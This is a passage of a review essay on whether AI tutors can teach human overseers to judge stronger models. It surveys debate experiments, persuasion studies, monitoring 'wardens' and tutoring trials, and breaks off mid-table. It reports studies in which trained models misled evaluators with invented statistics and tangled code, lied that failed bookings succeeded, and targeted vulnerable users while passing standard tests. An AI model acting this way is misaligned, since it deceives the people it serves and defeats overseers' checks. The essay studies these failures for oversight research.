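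They then had the teacher mislead the student, and its explanations lowered the student's performance to chance. Misled learners in Warner and colleagues' boat experiment did about as badly, but their partners could only choose which true evidence to show them, whereas a language model can write false explanations. The student model's result shows that weak learners can be easy to deceive, but not how much of the damage the teacher could have done by selecting true evidence alone.

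More recently, *RLPE* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model to write prompts that improve another model's performance. The prompt writer is in effect a tutor, rewarded for how well its student does. The paper notes that prompt optimizers are only as good as the language models behind them, and that researchers seldom measure how well a model writes prompts. Christiano hoped to train a network to propose texts by imitating people's suggestions. Using a reward instead of imitation could produce suggestions that no biologist would have made.

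It could also make the texts harder to read. Biddulph and Carroll never saw a completely uninterpretable prompt from GEPA, and they expect this to continue unless someone trains the optimizer to write illegible ones. Other methods that use gradients to choose each token can find random-looking strings that control a model's behaviour. A writer rewarded only for the student's score has no incentive to avoid such strings if they work. Human overseers couldn't use a z like that, so developers would need to reward readability separately.

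Kirchner and colleagues (2024) trained models to write solutions that a small model could check. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that this training aims at legible reasoning and not directly at true conclusions.

### Weak judges who get arguments but no lessons

Tutoring competes with methods that give the judge an argument about the case at hand without teaching her anything in advance. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues published *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, the broadest early comparison of such methods in which models both argued and judged. The tasks included reading comprehension, mathematics, programming, logic and questions about images. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on all the tasks when the experimenters randomly assigned the consultant a right or wrong answer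 to defend. Compared with a judge answering alone, debate improved accuracy on reading tasks where only the debaters could see the passage, but the results were mixed where the judge could see everything.

A hidden passage is a mild knowledge gap, like the hidden picture in Irving and colleagues' experiment. The mixed results come from tasks where the judge has the information but is worse at using it. These results suggest that some of debate's success in earlier experiments came from giving the judge evidence rather than helping the judge reason.

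Elasky and colleagues looked for conditions under which debate helps a judge that can see everything. In their version of debate, a strong model proposes an answer and argues for it. A critic, a copy of the same model, says whether it agrees and why. A weaker model reads both and decides whether the answer is correct. The consultancy version has no critic. Neither version requires a model to defend an answer it believes is wrong. That requirement made consultancy look bad in some earlier work.

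The study used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, all with answers that a computer can check. It measured macro-F1, which combines precision and recall separately for correct and incorrect answers and averages the two results. Accuracy would overstate the skill of a judge that approves everything. If 70% of the answers are correct, that judge has 70% accuracy but a macro-F1 of only 41%, because it never identifies a wrong answer.

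The table gives the share of problems that each model solves alone and the change in macro-F1, in percentage points, when debate replaces consultancy.

| Task | Debater | Judge | Debater alone | Judge alone | Change with debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
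| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |

The two small changes could be due to chance. With simpler instructions, the gain for the first pair was 7.3 points instead of 14.0, so the size of the effect depends partly on wording.

Where debate helped, it mostly stopped judges from approving wrong answers. They did so less often, by 7.3 to 10 points, but rejected correct answers about as often as before. The critic could name an input on which a program failed, or a puzzle example that the proposed rule didn't fit. Consultancy made judges more likely to agree with the proposer whether or not the answer was right. For training, approving a wrong answer is worse than rejecting a correct one, because it teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable.

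According to Elasky and colleagues, debate helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's claims. In the two pairs that did not benefit, critic and judge were about equally good at classifying answers. The judges also checked far less once a critic had spoken, and summarised its disagreement as if it were a witness's testimony. A gap in general ability does not explain which pairs benefited. Among the programming pairs, the gap between debater and judge was largest for Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B, at 13 points, and debate did not help them.

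Both conditions failed in the same two pairs, so the experiment can't show whether either alone would have been enough. Elasky and colleagues stress that five pairs are too few to establish a law. They also can't fully separate the two conditions from differences in overall capability.

The second condition matters for knowledge gaps. A judge can trace a program on the critic's input or compare a puzzle with the proposed rule, but a biologist may have no comparable way to check a critic's claim about a protein. Elasky and colleagues leave open whether their findings extend to subjects where a computer can't verify the answers. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) gives another reason for caution, because weak models would be poor substitutes for human judges if they respond differently to debate.

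Longer exchanges did not measurably help the judges, who did about as well when Elasky and colleagues removed the rebuttals and kept only the opening statements. A single independent critique therefore provided most of the benefit with less text. Elasky and colleagues propose that, before relying on debate, developers measure whether the critic classifies answers better than the judge and whether the judge verifies the critic's claims.

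That check would also show developers when tutoring might be worth the effort. If the critic knows more but the judge can't verify what it says, lessons could teach the judge how. These debate experiments don't test this, because the judge has the critique in front of it when it reaches its verdict. Experimenters could let a judge work through a few hundred critiques, then take the critic away and see whether the judge can find the flaws in new programs on its own.

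## Experiments that reward an AI for a judge's approval or belief

Experiments with model judges can't show how people respond to a system that gains by convincing them, so researchers have trained models on people's approval, selected replies for how far they shift people's beliefs, or told a model to win someone over. None of the participants were learning a subject in order to oversee an AI system. Successful persuasion also isn't always manipulation, since a model can persuade people of something true by showing them good evidence. The studies are still relevant to tutoring because a tutor rewarded for approval has the same incentive to win the judge over.

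### Approval without better answers

Asking people to judge every output would cost too much, so developers usually train models with a reward model, which predicts people's approval. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model trained this way gets better at a task or only better at making its answers look right.

In one task, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, a model wrote programs, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to test each one. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts.

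Wen and colleagues tried two rewards for the questions, in separate training runs. One imitated people's judgements of arguments about such passages, and the other imitated chatbot users' general preferences. For the programs, they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests in the set, because a pilot study had found that people usually write only two or three simple tests.

| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Wrong verdicts, before and after training | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
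|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The share of correct outputs barely changed. In one of the three cases, evaluators did worse than chance. Those who checked programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests, so lack of effort doesn't explain the result.

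The trained model's arguments cited invented statistics or carefully chosen quotations and contradicted themselves less often. Its programs had more tangled logic, so evaluators gave up reading them and relied on tests, which the programs tended to pass. One program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but its clear structure made the error easy to find.

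These evaluators differ from the ideal judge in the Bayesian persuasion example, who knew how often her approvals would be wrong. After the AI's training, more of them approved wrong answers to the reading questions with complete confidence. Wen and colleagues warn against treating these confidence ratings as true probabilities, because the payment scheme discouraged evaluators from admitting doubt.

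For comparison, Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for correct outputs. These models became more accurate and misled people far less, but on the reading questions their arguments were generally unconvincing and evaluators often said they were unsure. Rewarding correctness removed the incentive to mislead but gave the models no incentive to explain themselves well. Rewarding a tutor for its learner's results on a transfer test would provide that incentive.

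The models were small even for 2024, with about seven billion parameters, and the evaluators worked under time pressure. A biologist taking a twenty-hour course would have more time to notice mistakes, but her tutor would also have more time to influence her.

#### Adding an opponent

Wen and colleagues' evaluators heard only one side. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) compared debate with consultancy. The judges answered questions about a story they could not read, while the AI experts could read and quote it. A tool marked which quotations were genuine. To keep the comparison fair, transcripts in both formats could contain at most 900 words from the experts.

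In the final phase, which produced 953 judgements, people chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate and 78% after a consultancy. They were right 60% of the time with no help. Letting judges question the debaters did not change the judges' accuracy, although it let them ask about whatever confused them most.

Khan and colleagues then made the experts more persuasive by generating several versions of each argument and having another model pick the one most likely to convince a judge. In debates, this made verdicts more accurate because it helped the side with the right answer more than the other side. With consultants, it helped those defending wrong answers more, so verdicts became less accurate.

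Only the model judges faced experts of varying persuasiveness, so this contrast may not hold for people, especially given the later finding that people and weaker models respond differently to debate. If it does hold, selecting a lone tutor's lessons for approval would make its learner a worse judge, and adding a rival tutor could reverse the effect. But Khan and colleagues expect that without the quotation tool, a debater defending a wrong answer could invent a different story. They also note that a stronger model's knowledge may have no source to quote, as is usual with a knowledge gap.

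### Fitting the influence to the person

A model usually has no information about individual paid evaluators, so training can only find tricks that work on the average evaluator. A tutor, however, gets to know its learner. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when a model can tell its users apart.

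Researchers repeatedly retrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained model from Meta, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket but the tool failed. The simulated user couldn't see the error and tended to give a bad rating if the model mentioned it. After training, the model often claimed that the booking had succeeded or questioned whether the trip was a good idea. In another setting, simulated users asked for advice about a harmful action they were considering, such as trying a drug, and the model learned to leave out the negative consequences.

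The most important result for tutoring came from therapy-like conversations in which Williams and colleagues made only 2% of the simulated users "gameable", meaning that these users rewarded encouragement of harmful behaviour. The model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and encouraged their harmful behaviour, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The training descriptions portrayed gameable users as gullible or dependent, but the model also learned to target them when the descriptions did not. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no change from the original model, presumably because they contained few of the cues that triggered the behaviour.

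In getting to know its learners, a tutor could also learn which of them will approve a design without checking it. If it slanted only their courses, a random audit of a few courses might find only honest ones. If 2% of courses were slanted, a sample of 30 would miss all of them about 55% of the time.

Studies with real people have found much weaker effects from personalization. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) gave models information about people's initial opinions, their reasons for holding them and, in some conditions, their demographics. Personalization shifted opinions by an extra 0.43 points on average on a 100-point scale. In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) found no reliable benefit from giving a manipulative model a person's personality scores and answers to knowledge questions, though their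 120 participants may have been too few to detect one.

These findings are compatible with Williams and colleagues' result. Their simulated users wanted opposite things, so the model could earn the highest reward only by treating them differently. In political conversations, people seem to respond to much the same arguments, so a model gains little by tailoring them. A tutor would have a reason to treat learners differently if only the careless ones approved its flawed designs. The simulations can't show how common this is among real learners, since other language models supplied all the ratings.

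### How models change people's minds

Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 study also came close to rewarding a model directly for changing beliefs. In three experiments, 76,977 adults in the UK rated their agreement with a political statement, talked with one of 19 models and rated it again. The models argued for positions on 707 issues, in conversations that lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

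The researchers used more than 56,000 conversations to train a reward model that predicted how much each reply would change a person's opinion. At every turn, the persuading model generated at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. For two open-weight Llama models, this increased persuasion by 2.3 points on average. It raised the smaller model's effect from about 6 points to 9, matching one version of OpenAI's far larger GPT-4o. Models that already had extensive commercial training gained only about 0.6 points. Training the Llama models to copy earlier successful conversations did not significantly increase persuasion.

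Models were more persuasive when instructed to provide facts and evidence than when given any of seven alternative instructions, including to tell stories or appeal to moral values. The instruction to provide facts and evidence shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for an instruction simply to be as persuasive as possible. Models that made more checkable claims were generally more persuasive.

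They also tended to make more false ones. Instructing a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to provide facts lowered the share of its claims that were accurate from 78% to 62%. Selecting replies with the reward model lowered accuracy in the Llama models by 2.2 points. However, the false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a large Llama model to fabricate information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Across all conditions, false claims had no detectable additional effect after the researchers accounted for the total number of claims.

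A tutor rewarded for changing beliefs might therefore start teaching falsehoods even if true statements would have worked equally well. Developers could probably penalise false claims without making the tutor less convincing. They would still have to deal with true but selective claims, which the fact-checking did not measure. The study also can't show whether people's judgement improved, because political opinions have no answer key.

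Talking with GPT-4o changed opinions 41% more than reading a 200-word message it had written, and talking with GPT-4.5 changed them 52% more. This gives a tutor an advantage over a written guidebook both in conveying knowledge and in misleading people.

#### Outperforming expert persuaders

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI and human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, AI systems and humans argued for the same policies in text conversations. The AI systems moved opinions 8.2 points more than randomly recruited people did, 5.6 points more than the best performers in a persuasion tournament, 5.9 points more than professional canvassers, and 4.6 points more than 56 elite competitive debaters, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and been paid to research them.

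Forty-three of these debaters returned for about eight hours of coaching. They practised against the AI and saw what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. Afterwards they made more factual claims but did not become significantly more persuasive, and the AI still led by 4.1 points. The coaching taught them to imitate the AI, so the result doesn't show whether training could help people resist being persuaded by it.

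The AI's lead disappeared when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as the debaters. Before that, its replies had averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters. The restrictions also cut the number of checkable claims it made per conversation from about 37 to about 12. The restricted AI and the coached debaters were equally persuasive, to within about 1.7 points either way.

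Developers could limit a tutor's messages in the same way, but people might then learn less. When the AI had to be brief, people's ratings of how much they had learned fell by about 12 points out of 100. These ratings are a poor measure of learning, though, because people's sense of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with false claims as with accurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was also almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether people thought it had lied or made things up.

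These are correlations, and nobody tested what the participants had learned. The correlations are still a reason not to reward a tutor for how much its learners say they learned. The AI's lead over human persuaders was only slightly smaller among people who knew more about an issue (5.4 points) than among those who knew relatively little (7.0 points).

In the fourth experiment, the AI also changed what people did. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a control group, those who had talked with the AI gave 21.3 pence more, and those who had talked with professional canvassers gave 6.6 pence more. An appeal for a children's charity may be both effective and honest, so the amount raised doesn't measure manipulation.

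Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. But to influence a single approval decision, a misleading lesson only has to last until the judge gives her verdict.

### Attempts to protect the judge

Williams and colleagues tried two ways to correct the model during training. They mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, in some runs as much as 75% of it. The model then scored better on standard safety tests but remained almost as harmful in the therapy conversations. They also used GPT-4o-mini to remove conversations it classified as harmful before each round of training. This often helped, but in the booking task the model stopped lying about failed bookings and instead learned to talk users out of booking, which is harder to notice.

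Reading the model's reasoning was not a reliable alternative. Williams and colleagues let a trained model write private notes before replying, and in them it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. Wen and colleagues tried to detect misleading programs from a model's internal activity. Their method worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but did little better than guessing on the model that had learned to mislead people through ordinary training.

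Wachowiak and colleagues added a second language model, a "warden", to help the person being persuaded, without changing the persuader. The warden reads the conversation and can send the person private warnings, but it can't block anything or see the persuader's reasoning. Each of the 120 participants made four decisions with the help of an AI agent: which candidate to hire, what file access to give a coding assistant, which business strategy to present and which fund to invest in. In two of the four, chosen at random, the agent had a hidden goal that conflicted with the participant's task. For example, the investment adviser promoted a worse fund that paid it a high fee.

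The manipulative agents got the decision they wanted 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one. The reduction was between 38 and 45 points in three of the scenarios but only 19 in the hiring decision, where it was not statistically significant. Honest agents also became less effective with a warden, and the share of participants who made the appropriate decision with their help fell by 8.6 points. In the hiring task, for instance, the warden tended to treat an ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses as an attempt to steer the participant.

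As with a detector for manipulative techniques, the value of a warden depends on how common manipulation is. If one agent in a hundred is manipulative, the warden would prevent about 35 manipulated decisions in 10,000 conversations and spoil about 850 good ones. If both mistakes are equally harmful, the warden does more good than harm only when more than about one agent in five is manipulative. The threshold is lower where manipulation is much more harmful than excessive caution. Some of the caution also did little harm, since participants who refused a coding assistant access to a folder often offered to upload the specific files it needed.

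Wachowiak and colleagues also ran 16,212 simulated conversations across 14 scenarios, with language models in place of the participants. In their main comparison, wardens reduced the manipulative agents' success from 34.7% to 12.3%, while honest agents' success fell by 14.8 points. A warden no more capable than the model it protected reduced manipulation almost as far as one that matched the manipulator (to 13.5%, compared with 10.8%). If this holds for people, an overseer could get useful warnings about a tutor from a weaker model that she has more reason to trust. But the simulated participants predicted real people's decisions poorly.

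The simulations also suggest that some of the benefit comes from suspicion alone. Telling the simulated participants to be sceptical worked about as well as some of the wardens, though several other wardens did better. Wachowiak and colleagues can't yet tell whether people in the human study responded to the content of the advice, to seeing a warning at all or just to having a warden present.

Unlike a learner with a knowledge gap, the participants also had the candidates' profiles or the funds' expected returns in front of them, so a warning could prompt them to recheck the evidence.

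## Experiments on what people learn from AI systems

Tutoring has to give people knowledge they lack, whereas a warning can send them back to evidence they already have. Tutoring is hardest when no human has the knowledge yet. Evidence on that case comes mostly from board games, which *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* describes as a rare example of machine-discovered strategies shaping how people solve problems. Trials of AI tutors in schools and universities are much larger and better controlled, but they cover subjects that human teachers already know.

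### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Google DeepMind's AlphaZero became superhuman at chess by playing against itself, without learning from human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched AlphaZero's network for concepts that human players lack, then tried to teach some of them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

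AlphaZero combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search that tries out sequences of moves. For any position, the search produces a line of play that AlphaZero prefers and weaker lines that it rejects. At each step of a line, the network's internal activity is a long list of numbers. Let z⁺ₜ be this list at step t of the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ the list at the same step of a rejected one. Schut and colleagues look for a list of weights v such that

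v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every step t.

Among the lists that satisfy this, they take the one whose entries have the smallest total size, which leaves most entries at zero. The result is a candidate concept, which roughly stands for something the preferred line has more of throughout, such as active pieces. If a plan works by avoiding something, they reverse the inequality.

Nobody has to name the concept or label examples of it, so the search isn't limited to ideas that people already have. *Unsupervised Methods for Concept Discovery in AlphaZero*, a LessWrong post, relates this to ARC's problem of eliciting latent knowledge. It cites Collin Burns's argument that such methods should keep working on superhuman systems, at least in the average case.

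#### Filtering the candidates

To find ideas that AlphaZero learned late in training, Schut and colleagues used positions where two strong versions of the program disagreed about the best move. Many of the candidate ideas were still useless because they applied to only one position or because players already knew them.

The first filter tested whether another network could learn each candidate concept. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the teacher in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. Schut and colleagues trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. Students trained this way learned faster than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, so the gain didn't come only from copying a stronger player. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

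The second filter tested for novelty. Schut and colleagues recorded the network's activity on AlphaZero's games and on grandmasters' games, and extracted a set of basic patterns from each. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's patterns reconstructed it more accurately than the human ones, however many patterns they used. This removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first filter. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both.

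The novelty test compares patterns of activity and doesn't determine whether any player has ever had the idea. The first filter is based on the assumption that concepts an earlier network can learn are good candidates for teaching people. Only the last stage of the study tested that assumption.

#### The lessons and the scores

Each grandmaster first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines. Finally, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Schut and colleagues randomly divided the puzzles between the first and last stages, and never named or described a concept to the players.

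In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first attacks with the bishop, which provokes Black into advancing a pawn, and only then retreats to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance weakens the defence of Black's king, so White can profitably sacrifice the queen a few moves later. Without that advance, the same sacrifice would lose. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

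| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. But if each concept counts as one observation, the standard error is at least 0.3, so the evidence for a gain is weaker than the reported figure suggests. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept because the sample is so small.

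The study also had no control group. Grandmasters who had seen AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions might have improved just as much, because any such lesson could prompt a player to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it is less likely for players at this level, who already look for such moves routinely. The puzzles may also have differed in difficulty. The student networks were compared with a group trained on unrelated positions, and a similar group of players would have helped test these explanations. The players weren't tested again later, so the study can't show whether they retained what they learned.

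A puzzle counted as solved if the player found AlphaZero's move, so the scores measure how well the players predicted the program. The players learned only from examples, so nobody can inspect what they picked up. Schut and colleagues wrote their own descriptions of some concepts but warn that the descriptions may not fully capture the concepts. They suggest letting players try their own moves against AlphaZero to see why it rejects them, which would be a step towards the chess tutor that Kim and colleagues imagined.

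### What Go players learned from superhuman programs

AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and a free program based on similar techniques appeared in early 2017. According to *Computers and chess masters*, a review of AI's effect on elite players, Choi and colleagues found that the quality of human players' decisions had been fairly stable until then. It rose by more than half a percentage point within a year and levelled off about two points higher in less than two years. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones.

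Something else might have changed in 2017, so the timing alone doesn't show that the programs were responsible. Shin and colleagues therefore looked at players serving in the Korean Army, who had no access to the new software. These players did not improve significantly, while players with access did. This is the best evidence that the programs caused the improvement, although army life may affect a player's training in other ways.

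Players may also have copied moves without understanding them. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that human moves have matched the choices of a program similar to AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo, much more often since 2017. The paper suggests that people may be copying AI solutions and passing them on. Shin and colleagues found that more novel play was associated with better decisions after the programs appeared. The review interprets this as players devising strategies of their own, but a move that is new to human Go may still be one the player saw a program make.

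A player can win a game by copying the program's moves, because she only has to make them. An overseer has to recognise when the program's move is bad, and memorising its good moves wouldn't prepare her for that.

The improvement is also small compared with the remaining gap. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* compares Elo ratings, which predict how often one player will beat another. No human has exceeded 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. If the Elo formula holds over a gap this large, the best human could expect to win about one game in 1,600. Learning from these programs has made people better at playing one another, but this doesn't mean they can judge the programs' best play.

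### Better work with help, but no more learning

Go players use the programs to study and then play without them. In many other settings, people use an AI system while doing the work, so good work may reflect the system's ability more than their own. Experimenters therefore have to test people without the system to measure what they have learned.

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, did this with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school. About fifty classes took part in four 90-minute mathematics sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, students worked on practice problems, and then they took a closed-book exam. Each exam problem closely resembled one of the practice problems.

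During practice, some classes used GPT Base, a chat interface to OpenAI's GPT-4 with instructions to act as a tutor. Others used GPT Tutor, which had the correct solutions, the teachers' list of common student mistakes, and instructions to give hints without revealing the answer. The remaining classes had only their notes and textbooks. The table gives average scores out of 100, adjusted for differences such as students' earlier grades.

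| Help during practice | Practice | Exam without help |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbooks | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% but lowered exam scores by 17%. GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores and had no detectable effect on exam scores. GPT Tutor's guardrails prevented most of the harm, but students still learned no more than they would have from a textbook.

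GPT Base gave the right answer only 51% of the time, so Bastani and colleagues tested whether its mistakes explained the damage. They checked whether students did worse on exam problems when GPT Base was often wrong about the matching practice problem, and found that errors in its reasoning had no clear effect. The most common message from students was "What is the answer?", and Bastani and colleagues conclude that students relied on the system instead of working through the problems. Students also misjudged how much they had learned. Those with GPT Base didn't think they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor believed they had done better on the exam.

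A more recent trial in a university course on mathematical proof had a similar outcome. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) compares 75 students randomly given early access to AI help with 78 who received it later. With access, the first group scored 2.56 points higher on homework. On a midterm without AI, they scored an estimated 2.47 points lower after adjustment for an earlier midterm, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The homework scores alone would have suggested that students were learning from the system. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes three other experiments, by Liu and colleagues, in which AI help improved performance in mathematics and reading but reduced people's persistence and performance on later tasks without it.

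When a tutor helps an overseer reach a verdict, the verdict may mostly reflect the tutor's judgment. If the biologist asks the tutor whether a design is safe and repeats its answer, her approval adds no independent check, even if the answer is accurate.

### Trials in which students learned more

Other trials have found gains on tests taken without AI. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared a custom AI tutor with well-taught classes in a Harvard physics course. Over two consecutive weeks, 194 students had a lesson on surface tension and a lesson on fluid flow, one with the tutor and the other in class. Judging by tests before and after each lesson, students learned significantly more with the tutor, and they spent less time. The tests did not measure how much students remembered later.

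People prepared much of what the tutor used. According to KQED, an American public broadcaster, students worked through the same activities as in class, and the tutor received the feedback notes that the instructor had prepared for the lesson. It was also instructed to encourage students to try a problem before it revealed the answer. The Harvard Gazette adds that the researchers see the benefit mainly in first introductions to difficult material, which would free class time for more advanced work.

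A tutor may not need such careful design if students use it well. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. They allowed ordinary ChatGPT in half the sessions and prohibited it in the rest. Everyone then took a test without AI. Students who had been allowed ChatGPT scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. At a second session a week later, they were still 3.9 points ahead on another test without AI, and they also wrote better essays without it.

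The gains depended on what students did with ChatGPT. Contractor and Reyes classified 61% of the students who used it as working with it, mainly by asking for explanations, and 9% as having it do the work for them. Students who had it do the work submitted better first essays than students without AI, but lost that advantage a week later. The students chose how to use ChatGPT, so the two groups of users may have differed from the start. Still, the difference fits Bastani and colleagues' explanation, since the students in their study did worse when they could just ask for answers.

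#### Larger and more recent trials

*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these trials, which covered 7,200 students in 55 classes over three semesters, mostly in applied subjects such as statistics and data analysis. Instructors designed their own AI tools, including coaches that ask questions and simulated clients for students to interview. The researchers randomly assigned classes to use the tools immediately or a term later, and compared the results with the same instructors' earlier terms.

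Scores on supervised exams without AI rose by 0.32 standard deviations, which would move a student from the middle of a typical class to about the 63rd percentile. The uncertainty is large, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.06 to 0.59. The analysis covered 4,768 students after exclusions. The researchers excluded ten classes whose exams could not rule out AI use, which was sensible but not planned in advance. They also excluded two classes that never properly used the tools, but including them gave similar results.

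Exam scores improved, but the estimated effect on satisfaction in course evaluations was slightly negative and not statistically significant. Yet in a separate survey of students who had used the tools, those who said the tools had improved their experience outnumbered those who said the opposite 16 to 1. Developers who rewarded a tutor for learners' ratings would therefore get different signals depending on which question they asked.

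A trial of the tutoring platform Medly in British secondary schools found a gain of similar size. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) reports that pupils revising science with Medly scored an adjusted average of 13.95 marks on the final test, against 11.39 for pupils revising as usual. But of the 929 pupils who took the first test, only 644 took the final one. Dropout was 33.2% in the comparison group and 27.7% in the Medly group, so the remaining pupils in the two groups may no longer have been comparable.

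*StudentBench* (2026) compares AI and human tutors in preparing students for the GRE, an admissions test for graduate study. The two produced equivalent gains, meaning that any difference was within a quarter of a standard deviation. Both kinds of tutor saw each student's mistakes on a first test, but neither saw the questions on the second. The researchers also told the AI tutors not to guess what those questions would be. They took these precautions against reward hacking, since a tutor that knew the questions could raise scores by teaching only those questions. A test of knowledge transfer to overseers would need the same precautions.

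### From students to overseers

Some findings about how to design tutors should carry over to teaching overseers. Several of the successful tutors made learners attempt a problem before seeing the answer, and an overseer's tutor could do the same. In the biologist's case, it could ask her to judge a practice design before telling her what happened in the laboratory.

That exercise depends on somebody knowing what happened. School subjects have answer keys, and teachers have spent decades finding out which mistakes students make and which explanations help. GPT Tutor received solutions and common mistakes, and the Harvard tutor received an expert's notes. In the 19-university trial, one instructor abandoned the planned tools because their answers weren't accurate enough and there was no time to improve them. Instructors can make that decision because they know the subject, but nobody could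 check a tutor's lessons this way if the lessons were about a pattern in protein folding that only the model had learned.

The AlphaZero study does involve knowledge that people probably lacked, but its learners were players from the top 0.004%. Schut and colleagues chose them because they suspected that only experts at the edge of human knowledge could learn such concepts. If only leading experts can learn what a model knows, few people will be able to oversee it. Studies of other professionals also suggest that experience can matter. Contractor and Reyes cite work by Autor and colleagues, in which practice with an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. They also cite Shen and Tamkin, who found that software developers who learned an unfamiliar programming library with AI help did substantially worse on a later test without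 it.

The grandmasters learned from a few dozen puzzles, which is at least as fast as many oversight decisions would require. But they were taught only concepts that had already proved easy to teach to another network. The study does not show whether people could learn the concepts that were filtered out, or how much of AlphaZero's strength depends on them.

The tutors in these trials also had nothing to gain from what students later decided. A pupil who learns chemistry from Medly doesn't go on to approve or reject Medly's own chemical designs. AlphaZero was rewarded in training for winning games, and researchers chose the examples that the grandmasters saw. The results therefore show what people can learn from a system that has no incentive to slant its lessons. An experiment could test how rewarding approval changes this by teaching the same material with two sets of tutors, one selected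 for how often learners approve their designs and the other for how well learners do on unaided tests. Both groups of learners would then judge new designs, including some with flaws that the tutors selected for approval had an incentive to leave out of their lessons.

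## Experiments that measure understanding separately from confidence

Suppose the biologist has finished a course with an AI tutor. She says she understands the system's protein designs much better, and she accepts 85 of the next 100, up from 65. She may have learned why the designs work, or she may only have learned to trust the system. Either could explain both her statement and her higher approval rate, so experimenters need measures that would give different results in the two cases.

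Researchers have used at least six measures, and each can improve for reasons other than better judgement.

| Measure | What experimenters record | What else could raise it |
|---|---|---|
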